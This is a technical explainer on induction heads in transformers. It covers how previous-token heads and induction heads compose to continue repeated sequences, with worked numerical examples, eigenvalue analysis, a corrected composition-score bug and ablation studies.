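# Induction Heads and Their Composition with Previous-Token Heads

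## What is an induction head, and what parts of a transformer does it use?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a story introduces a character with an invented surname, Tavrock. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a rare name usually splits into several. Say this one splits into "Tav" and "rock". At the first mention, the model is unlikely to predict "rock" after "Tav". When "Tav" appears again a few paragraphs later, the model gives "rock" a high probability, even though the name never appeared in its training data.

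The rule behind this prediction is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, B becomes more likely as the next token.

The induction rule applies whatever tokens A and B are, although trained heads only approximate this, and some may favour certain kinds of A or B. The rule therefore works even on text quite unlike the training data, including strings of random tokens, as long as what happened earlier in the text is a fair guide to what comes later. A model could make some of the same predictions from a table of word pairs stored in its weights, which might record that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But training fixes such a table, so it would not help with a name invented afterwards, and covering every pair in a typical vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would take 2.5 billion entries.

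The idea of an induction head comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed very small transformers and found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and defined the heads more strictly, by their behaviour. They explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, since the heads generalise from evidence earlier in the current text.

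### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model looks up in a learned table $W_E$. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result back in, so after any number of layers, the residual stream at a position is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added there.

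Because each layer only adds to the vector, information written by an early layer stays available to later ones unless some component cancels it. The vector also has room for this added information. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that researchers often study, it has 768 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions in the models they examined. One position can therefore hold its own token in one set of directions and facts about other tokens in another, which induction depends on.

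At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position, so the vector at position 10 yields a prediction for token 11. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much a single component contributed to the logit of "rock".

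A standard transformer layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms information within each position. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs, whose weights are much easier to analyse. This is a drastic simplification, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their equations also omit the rescaling step before each layer, as do the formulas below.

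### What an attention head computes

For each position, an attention head determines which positions to read from and copies information from them. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, meaning that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. This prevents the model from looking up the token it has to predict.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices:

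$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ describes what position $i$ is looking for, the key $k_i$ is what it offers for other positions to match against, and the value $v_i$ is what it passes on if another position attends to it. To find how strongly position $i$ should attend to an earlier position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key, then applies a softmax across all the permitted positions:

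$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. The exponential makes attention quite selective. For example, a position whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight.

The weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Heads often attend to a default position instead. When the current token had not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text. That token's value vector is small, so attending to it has little effect.

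Finally, the head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

### The QK and OV circuits

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. One could double every entry of $W_Q$ and halve every entry of $W_K$ without changing a single prediction, so neither matrix means much alone. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply them together:

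$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The score becomes $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and the head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. $W_{QK}$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

For a head in the first layer, one can go further and express both in terms of tokens:

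$$W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Both are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the first table gives the attention score between a current token and an earlier one, leaving position aside. An entry in the second gives the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. If the large positive entries of the second table lie on its diagonal, then attending to "rock" raises the logit of "rock", and the head copies. (Usage varies a little. Elhage and colleagues often keep the word "circuit" for these token-by-token tables, while Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it for the smaller matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.)

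A head always uses its QK and OV circuits together, but a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues supports treating them separately. If we run an attention-only model once, save all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and only the OV circuits still matter. All the nonlinearity in the original run therefore comes from choosing where to attend, which the QK circuits do.

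### What a single attention layer can do

With these pieces one can write out a one-layer attention-only model in full. If $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$, as a vector with a single 1 in the place for that token, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \; + \; \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The first term depends on the current token alone, so the most it can learn is the table of word pairs described earlier. Each head's term involves three tokens: an earlier one, the current one, and the candidate for the next. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting patterns skip-trigrams. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example "keep … in → mind". If "keep" occurs anywhere earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind".

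A head that implements skip-trigrams makes characteristic errors because it doesn't relate the current token to the next one directly. Its QK circuit relates the earlier token to the current one, and its OV circuit relates the earlier token to the next one. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The model can avoid this if different heads learn the two phrases, but Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of single heads.

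One-layer models devote a lot of capacity to copying from earlier text. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the model Elhage and colleagues examined were mainly copying heads. At the second "Tav" in the Tavrock story, such a head might well attend back to "rock" and raise its logit, but only if training had already given "Tav" and "rock" a high attention score because "rock" is a plausible continuation of "Tav" in general. The head would attend just as readily to a "rock" at the same position that had followed a different token, because it computes the key for "rock" from that token's own embedding and position, which don't include what came before it.

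In one narrow exception, a head in a one-layer model comes close to induction. The name "Ralph" is often one token when it follows a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Some heads learn to attend from a bare "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and then predict "alph". The earlier token contains both halves of the pattern, so the head doesn't need information about the tokens next to it. For Tavrock, by contrast, the model needs to store information about the preceding token at the position of "rock".

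### How one head builds on another

A second attention layer can use such a record, because it reads the residual stream after the first layer has written to it. At position $j$ it finds

$$x'_j = x_j + \sum_{h} \sum_{m \le j} A^{h}_{jm}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_m$$

which is the original vector plus whatever the first-layer heads have brought in from other positions. The second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from this enriched vector, and Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition according to which of them uses the earlier head's output:

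- **K-composition:** the later head's keys include a term $W_K W^{h}_{OV}\, x_m$. What a position offers for matching now depends on some other position.
- **Q-composition:** the same thing happens in the queries, through $W_Q W^{h}_{OV}\, x_m$, and changes what the current position is looking for.
- **V-composition:** the term is $W_V W^{h}_{OV}\, x_m$, and the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved once.

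V-composition adds less than K- or Q-composition because two heads that move information one after the other behave like a single head with attention pattern $A^{2}A^{1}$ and output matrix $W^{2}_{OV}W^{1}_{OV}$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. K- and Q-composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way. They change the second head's attention pattern, which lets it select positions by criteria that no first-layer head could apply.

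The standard induction head relies mainly on K-composition. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) explains why by comparing ordinary left-to-right models with masked diffusion models, which predict tokens hidden behind a mask. In a left-to-right model, the current token is visible, so its embedding can supply the query directly. At a masked position the token is hidden, so the small models in that study had to build the query, as well as the key, from neighbouring tokens, using Q- and K-composition together.

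### The previous-token head

The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one and copies its identity to the current position.

The QK circuit of a previous-token head has to work by position, since the preceding token could be anything. For models that add a position embedding to the residual stream, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a query that comes from the embedding of position $i$ and gives a high score when the key carries the embedding of position $i-1$. One matrix can do this for every $i$ if the position embeddings are sine and cosine waves, because a shift by one position is then a fixed rotation. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream and instead makes the query–key product depend on the distance between the two positions. A head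 in these models can also learn to prefer a distance of one.

The OV circuit then writes the preceding token into the residual stream, ideally in directions that the current token's own embedding does not use. After the first layer, the position of "rock" holds both the current token, "rock", and the previous token, "Tav", and a later head can read either one. In its simplest form, the induction circuit is a previous-token head together with an induction head whose keys read the previous-token information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a set of components in a model, with the connections between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour, and gives this pair of heads as one example.

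## How do the two heads complete a repeated sequence, step by step?

By the time the second "Tav" appears in the Tavrock story, the previous-token head has already labelled the earlier "rock" with the token before it, "Tav". The induction head now has to find that label and copy the token that carries it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the whole process into five computations:

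1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "rock", it attends to "Tav".
2. The same head copies the token it finds into the residual stream, in a part of the vector separate from the current token.
3. The induction head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. The query comes from the current token, the key from what the previous-token head wrote, and the value from the token at the attended position. Singh and colleagues call this routing.
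4. The induction head matches the query to the keys. At the second "Tav" the query is "Tav", and the key at "rock" is also "Tav".
5. The induction head copies the value to the output, which raises the logit of "rock".

Singh and colleagues studied two-layer attention-only models that had to learn labels from a single example. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The character corresponds to "Tav" and its label to "rock". The routing in these models was somewhat more complicated than in the list, because the values also drew on the output of first-layer heads.

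The circuit fails without correct routing. If the induction head took its keys from the current token at each position, the second "Tav" would match the first "Tav", and the head would predict "Tav" again. If the head instead took its values from the previous-token label, it would attend to "rock" correctly but still predict "Tav".

In this version of the circuit, the induction head attends directly to B. The previous-token head has already shifted every key by one position, so the key that matches A is at B. The induction head therefore doesn't need to find the earlier A and then move forward one position, as people sometimes describe it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirmed this offset in a small trained model by averaging attention over the nine heads in each layer. First-layer attention fell on the previous token, and second-layer attention fell on the token after the first occurrence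 of the repeated one.

### A worked example

In this example, the vocabulary has five tokens (START, A, B, C and D) and the text is START A B C D A. The model should predict B next. Each token is written as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1, so A is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) specifies by hand every weight of a two-layer transformer that performs induction. Each head appends its output to the residual vector as a new block instead of adding it to the existing numbers, which makes the vector easy to read. The example here follows the simplest case, where the induction head matches a single preceding token, and leaves out a positional correction discussed below.

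After the first layer, each position holds ten numbers: five for the current token and five for the previous one. At B, the vector is

$$(0, 0, 1, 0, 0 \;|\; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$$

which records a B preceded by an A. The induction head then uses the QK circuit

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows stand for the two blocks at the query position, the columns for the two blocks at the key position, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The only non-zero entry compares the current token at the query position with the previous token at the key position. If they are the same, the score is $\beta$, and otherwise it is 0. (The example absorbs the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ into $\beta$.)

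At the final A, the scores and attention weights are as follows:

| Position | Current token | Previous-token block | Score | Attention if β = 5 | Attention if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 3 | B | A | β | 0.967 | 0.596 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 5 | D | C | 0 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 6 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 | 0.081 |

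Each of the five positions that don't match contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, so the attention on B is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+5)$, which is about 0.97 for $\beta = 5$ and 0.60 for $\beta = 2$.

In a longer text, the positions that don't match together take more of the attention. With 2,048 positions, the context size of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single match with $\beta = 5$ would get only about 7% of the attention. A $\beta$ of about 11 would bring it back to 97%. The required $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a head can still work over long texts, but it needs much larger scores than in this toy example.

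Next, the OV circuit turns attention into logits. Suppose it adds $\gamma$ times the one-hot vector of each attended token, weighted by attention, and that nothing else affects the prediction. With $\gamma = 6$ and $\beta = 5$, the logit of B is 5.80. A gets 0.08, because two positions hold an A, and the other three tokens get 0.04 each. The final softmax then gives B a probability of 0.99. With $\beta = 2$, the logit of B falls to 3.58 and its probability to 0.83. (D'Angelo and colleagues leave out this last softmax and read the attention-weighted tokens directly as probabilities, which would give B 0.97 and 0.60.)

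A real vocabulary again requires larger numbers. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all the others have a logit of 0, B needs a logit of about 10.8 to reach a probability of one half.

The example also assumes a perfect previous-token head, but the circuit still works with some error. Suppose the first head puts 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the current one (except at START, which can attend only to itself). With $\beta = 5$, the score at B drops from 5 to 4, and the two positions that hold an A now score 1 each. B still gets 87% of the attention because its score is at least 3 higher than any other.

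The example therefore depends on three quantities: how sharply the first head attends to the previous token, the matching strength $\beta$, and the copying strength $\gamma$. Experiments suggest that these three are enough. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, training could change the weights of a simplified two-layer model in only 19 independent ways. In practice, only three of the 19 quantities describing these changes became large: those for attending to the previous item, matching and copying. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the model learned the task slightly faster.

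### The start of the text, and what happens without a match

The example needs the START token. Without it, the first A in the text A B C D A has nothing before it, so the previous-token head can only attend to that A itself and falsely labels it "preceded by A".

At the final A, the query now matches two positions, the first A and B, and each gets about 49.5% of the attention when $\beta = 5$. The final A also gets a little attention, so the model gives A a slightly higher probability than B (0.47 against 0.46, with $\gamma = 6$). A larger $\beta$ doesn't help because it raises both scores equally.

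With START in place, the first position still labels itself with its own token, but this is harmless because START never appears again. D'Angelo and colleagues also show how to do without START by giving the induction head a positional term that suppresses the first position, whatever its label. Even without either remedy, the false match is a minor problem in practice because it arises only when the text's first token appears again.

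START also gives the induction head somewhere to attend when nothing matches. At D in the original example, no earlier position has the label D, so all five scores are 0 and each position gets 20% of the attention. The head would then produce noise by copying a little of every token so far.

The head can avoid this if START has a fixed score between 0 and $\beta$. With a score of 3, START gets 83% of the attention at D. However, START also takes attention away from real matches. At the final A, the attention on B falls from 97% to 86% if $\beta$ stays at 5, but raising $\beta$ to 7 increases it to 98%.

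Attending to START has little effect when its value vector is small, as it was in the models of Elhage and colleagues. D'Angelo and colleagues instead use a START token that stands for an equal mixture of all tokens, so attending to it adds the same amount to every candidate and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Larger trained models show the same switch between resting and matching. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-2 and models from the Pythia and Llama families on a start token followed by a random sequence and then an exact copy of it. During the first pass, induction heads kept their attention on the start token. During the second, 84 to 93% of their attention moved to the matching positions. Previous-token heads behaved the same way throughout, which fits their role in the circuit, because any token might repeat and they therefore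 have to label every position in advance.

### The matching rule as a formula

Elhage and colleagues write the matching rule as a single term in the QK circuit of the induction head:

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is a tensor product, which here separates the movement of information between positions from the comparison of tokens. The first factor, Id, is the identity, so the query uses the token at the current position. The second factor, $A^{\text{prev}}$, is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves each token one position forward, so each key uses the token before its position. $W$ then scores each pair of tokens.

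Written out for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, again leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the term is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top} W \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\, t_m \;\approx\; t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$. The approximation holds when the previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on position $j-1$. Reading the product for $W$ from right to left, the model embeds the preceding token, passes it through the OV circuit of the previous-token head, and compares the result with the embedding of the current token.

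For induction, $W$ must have large positive entries on its diagonal, which pairs each token with itself, and smaller entries elsewhere. The induction head's OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, must have the same pattern so that attending to B raises the logit of B more than that of any other token. In the worked example, the two matrices are $\beta I$ and $\gamma I$. Elhage and colleagues tested for both properties in trained models by examining the eigenvalues of these matrices.

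Matrices of this form treat all tokens alike, so no part of the circuit depends on what a token means, as *What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out in its walk-through.

The term above is one of several in the full QK circuit. The query and key positions each hold a current token and a previous token, which allows four comparisons. Comparing current token with current token, for instance, would send the head back to the earlier A. In a clean induction head, the comparison of the query's current token with the key's previous-token label outweighs the other three. Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of the attended token then hardly matters for the match. The head attends to B because A came before it, and would attend just as strongly to any other token in B's place.

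### Keeping two tokens apart in one vector

The worked example gives each token its own block, but in a real model the previous-token head adds its output to the same vector that holds the current token. If it wrote A in the same form as A's own embedding, the position of B would hold the sum of the two embeddings, with nothing to show which token came first. The induction head's query for A would then match the first A as well as B, and even at B the head would copy both tokens.

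The two copies therefore have to occupy directions that later heads can tell apart. One way to do this is to double the width of the vector. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can perform basic induction if its residual stream is twice as wide as the token embeddings. In that construction, the first head attends only by position and the second only by content.

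But the separation need not be exact. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes the OV circuit of the previous-token head as a "remapping" that turns a token's embedding into a second vector for the same token. Even a random matrix does this well, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or 0.04 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

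The induction head can then match the two versions of each token with

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k e_k \left( W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_k \right)^{\top}$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. Each term in the sum stores one pair, and gives a high score when the query contains the original version of a token and the key contains the remapped version. At the position of B, the embedding of B is still present, but it hardly overlaps with any remapped vector, so it adds only a little noise to the score. Bietti and colleagues call a matrix of this kind an associative memory. They write the OV circuit of the induction head in the same way, as a sum of pairs that link each token's value to its output logit.

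Large models seem to keep the label in a fairly small part of the residual stream. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) found that the directions previous-token heads write to closely match the directions induction heads read from. In GPT-2, they took the 50 directions, out of 768, that the induction heads' QK circuits read most strongly. They then edited a quarter of all the attention heads so that their scores could use only those directions, and the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell only mildly. When they instead removed just those 50 directions, accuracy dropped sharply.

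### Can one head carry enough information?

A single head is much narrower than the residual stream. To copy B, a head in GPT-2 Small has to use a value vector of 64 numbers to encode which of about 50,000 tokens B is.

This rules out the ideal circuit of the worked example. The matrix $\gamma I$ for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, which means its outputs span 50,000 independent directions. A 64-dimensional head can only implement a matrix of rank 64 or less, and the same limit applies to the matching matrix $W$. So no single head in GPT-2 Small can match or copy every token without also responding, to some extent, to other tokens.

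An approximate version is still possible, because the diagonal entries only have to be larger than the rest. Suppose each token had its own random direction in 64 dimensions. Two tokens would typically overlap by about 0.125, and the closest of the 50,000 others would overlap with B by about 0.5. If the head gave B a logit of 20, the closest competitor would get about 10, and B would still have more than 99% of the probability. Induction is therefore possible despite the limit on head dimension, but it requires an efficient code for tokens and a strong copying circuit.

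Matching A is easier than predicting B. Matching only requires distinguishing A from the other tokens in the text, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand, whereas predicting B requires scoring it above every other token in the vocabulary. A model can therefore compress the label "preceded by A" heavily, which fits the finding that 50 directions were nearly enough for matching in GPT-2.

Related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so they are harder for a narrow head to separate than the random embeddings used in this calculation. A head that copies "rock" will probably also raise the logit of "rocks". Elhage and colleagues saw this in one-layer models, where copying heads also raised the logits of similar tokens, though by less than the copied token's. Several induction heads together could reduce the problem, since each can preserve a different set of 64 directions and the model adds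 their contributions to the logits.

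## What did the weights of small trained models show?

D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights of the circuit in the worked example by hand. To see what training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on text and examined how its heads were connected. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

With twelve heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs in which a second-layer head could read a first-layer head's output, and it could do so through its queries, keys or values. The researchers therefore needed a way to measure the strength of each connection from the weights alone.

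### Measuring how strongly two heads compose

Their measure, the composition score, compares what the first-layer head writes with what the second-layer head reads. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

where the superscripts give the layer and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first head writes in directions that the second head's keys ignore, the product in the numerator is close to zero. Dividing by the two separate norms removes the overall size of the weights. For Q-composition, $W_{QK}^{2}$ becomes its transpose, and for V-composition it becomes $W_{OV}^{2}$.

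Unrelated heads also score above zero, because random directions overlap a little. With a 768-dimensional residual stream, two random matrices score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If one head wrote to exactly the 64 directions that another read from, with equal strength in each, the score would be $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape, to count only overlap beyond chance.

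The resulting diagram was very simple. The only composition that stood out was K-composition, and all of it came from a single first-layer head. That head attended mostly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads that read from it were the ones the researchers named induction heads. Most other heads seemed to work alone, like the skip-trigram heads of a one-layer model. (A software bug affected this diagram. The corrected version, discussed below, is less tidy but keeps the link to the previous-token head.)

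### The test on repeated random tokens

Elhage and colleagues first looked at where these heads attended in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for example within names such as "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. But one paragraph is weak evidence, especially a famous one that the model may have seen in training.

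They then drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The induction heads still found the earlier copies and attended to the token that came next in them.

Ordinary word statistics can't explain this result. The sequence is random, so its repetition is the only pattern that helps predict the next token. A head relying on learned pairs, like the copying heads of one-layer models, would favor the correct token only by chance.

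A head that always looked back a fixed distance would also attend to the right token in this test, since each copy of the sequence has the same length. The Harry Potter text makes this explanation unlikely, because names in ordinary prose recur at irregular distances.

Neither text shows how the heads find the right position. They cannot do this by passing position information to each other, because these models never write position embeddings into the residual stream. To check the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers examined the weights again.

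### What the eigenvalues say about matching and copying

If the two-head account is right, an induction head's matching matrix ($W$ in the previous section) and its OV circuit should both relate each token mainly to itself. Both matrices are too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $M$ is the OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For instance, $v$ might have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to plural words would then make plural words more likely and singular words less likely, and attending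 to singular words would do the opposite.

A simple case with two tokens shows why the sign matters. A head that copies both tokens equally could have the OV circuit

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 2. If the head instead predicted whichever token it did not attend to, the 2s would move off the diagonal and the eigenvalues would be 2 and −2. A random matrix tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. A head with nearly all positive eigenvalues is therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

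Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal (here 3). Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They also looked at the diagonals directly, and at how often a token raised its own logit more than any other token's. These measures supported the same conclusion as the eigenvalues.

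The researchers then plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were for matching and for copying. All the induction heads fell in the corner where both were highly positive.

One could object that this is circular, because the researchers chose these heads for their strong K-composition and the matching matrix is itself the K-composition term. Elhage and colleagues replied that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive composition. Reversing the sign of an induction head's query weights would leave its composition score unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue of its matching matrix negative, so the head would attend less to matches instead of more. The K-composition score also doesn't involve the second head's OV circuit, so it could not have selected for copying. This seems a good answer, although the bug complicates it slightly.

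### The correction

After publication, the researchers found an error in a software library they had written for these calculations. Each head's matrices are very large but have a rank of at most 64, which allows some shortcuts. In particular, the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so by multiplying in a different order one can work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, for which it is invalid. For example, take

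$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $AB$ has a norm of 1, while $BA$ is zero.

For K-composition, the numerator of the score should have been the first of these two quantities, but the library calculated the second (or, in some cases, another reordering):

$$\lVert W_Q^{2\top} W_K^{2}\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1} \rVert_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert W_K^{2}\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\, W_Q^{2\top} \rVert_F$$

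The second expression multiplies the first head's value weights by the second head's query weights. The result is large only if the second head builds its query from the same kind of information that the first head moves. Induction heads do this, since their queries and the previous-token labels both encode which token is present. The faulty score therefore highlighted induction circuits and hid most other kinds of composition, which is why the diagram looked clean.

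The error affected only that diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but more heads compose than in the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one. Elhage and colleagues had already described something similar in other two-layer models, and presumed that the extra head lets some induction heads match more than one preceding token.

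Most of the case for the circuit holds despite the faulty composition score. The test on random tokens doesn't use that score, and the shortcut is valid for eigenvalues. The reply to the circularity objection is a little weaker, because the faulty score was already biased towards heads whose queries and labels use the same information, which is part of what the matching test measures. But the score was still a norm, so it could not distinguish heads that attend more to matches from heads that attend less to them.

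At least two of the model's induction heads have a more complicated circuit than the minimal one, so the claim that one first-layer head accounts for all of the model's composition was wrong.

### Weaknesses of the composition score

The composition score can be misleading even when calculated correctly, because a head uses some of its 64 directions much more strongly than others, and the strongest ones dominate the score. Two heads can score highly because they share one strong direction, even if their other 63 barely overlap. Two heads that overlap broadly in weaker directions can also get a low score.

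*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) points out these problems and also finds that routine preprocessing to simplify the weights changes the score substantially. It proposes an alternative, the projection kernel, which ignores the strength of each direction. The kernel takes the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to and the 64-dimensional space that another reads from, finds the angles $\theta_i$ between them, and adds up $\cos^2 \theta_i$. The result is 64 if the two spaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random spaces within 768 dimensions, it would average about 5.3.

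The researchers repeated the 2021 analysis on a publicly available two-layer attention-only model, using its two strongest previous-token heads and two strongest induction heads. The projection kernel showed a strong K-composition link between the top induction head and each of the previous-token heads. The composition score showed only one of these links clearly, and gave relatively high values to many unrelated pairs.

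This suggests that diagrams based on the composition score can omit parts of an induction circuit. However, the projection kernel showed no strong link from either previous-token head to the second induction head, so it is unclear where the second induction head gets its labels. Another drawback of the kernel is that it ignores strength, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its most important one. Neither measure can show whether the model relies on a link when it makes a prediction, because testing that requires intervening on the running model.

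### Circuits with several heads of each kind

Singh and colleagues did this in the two-layer models that learned to label handwritten characters. Each layer had eight heads. The model they studied in most detail answered 99.99% of its training examples correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two labels in the input.

All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree, attending more to the correct label than to the other one. The model reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest, Head 3, left on in that layer. But switching off Head 3 alone also left accuracy at about 98%, because the weaker heads together made up for it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

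Researchers usually test whether a head matters by removing it and checking whether the model performs worse. In this model, that test would have made seven of the eight heads appear to do nothing, although several of those seven performed well above chance on their own. The heads' contributions add up, since the model's error fell steadily as the researchers switched heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

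The first layer was also redundant. The researchers identified three of its heads (1, 2 and 5) as previous-token heads from their attention patterns. To find out what each first-layer head contributed, they ran the intact model and saved either the attention patterns or the value vectors of the second layer. They then removed some first-layer heads and ran the model again using the saved patterns or values. If the model stays accurate with the saved attention patterns, the removed heads mattered mainly for where the second layer attends, whereas if it stays accurate with the saved values, they mattered mainly for what that layer copies.

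| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns put back | Accuracy with values put back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The three previous-token heads help the induction heads find the right position, as the two-head account predicts. The other five heads' contribution is almost entirely to the values that the induction heads copy, which is V-composition.

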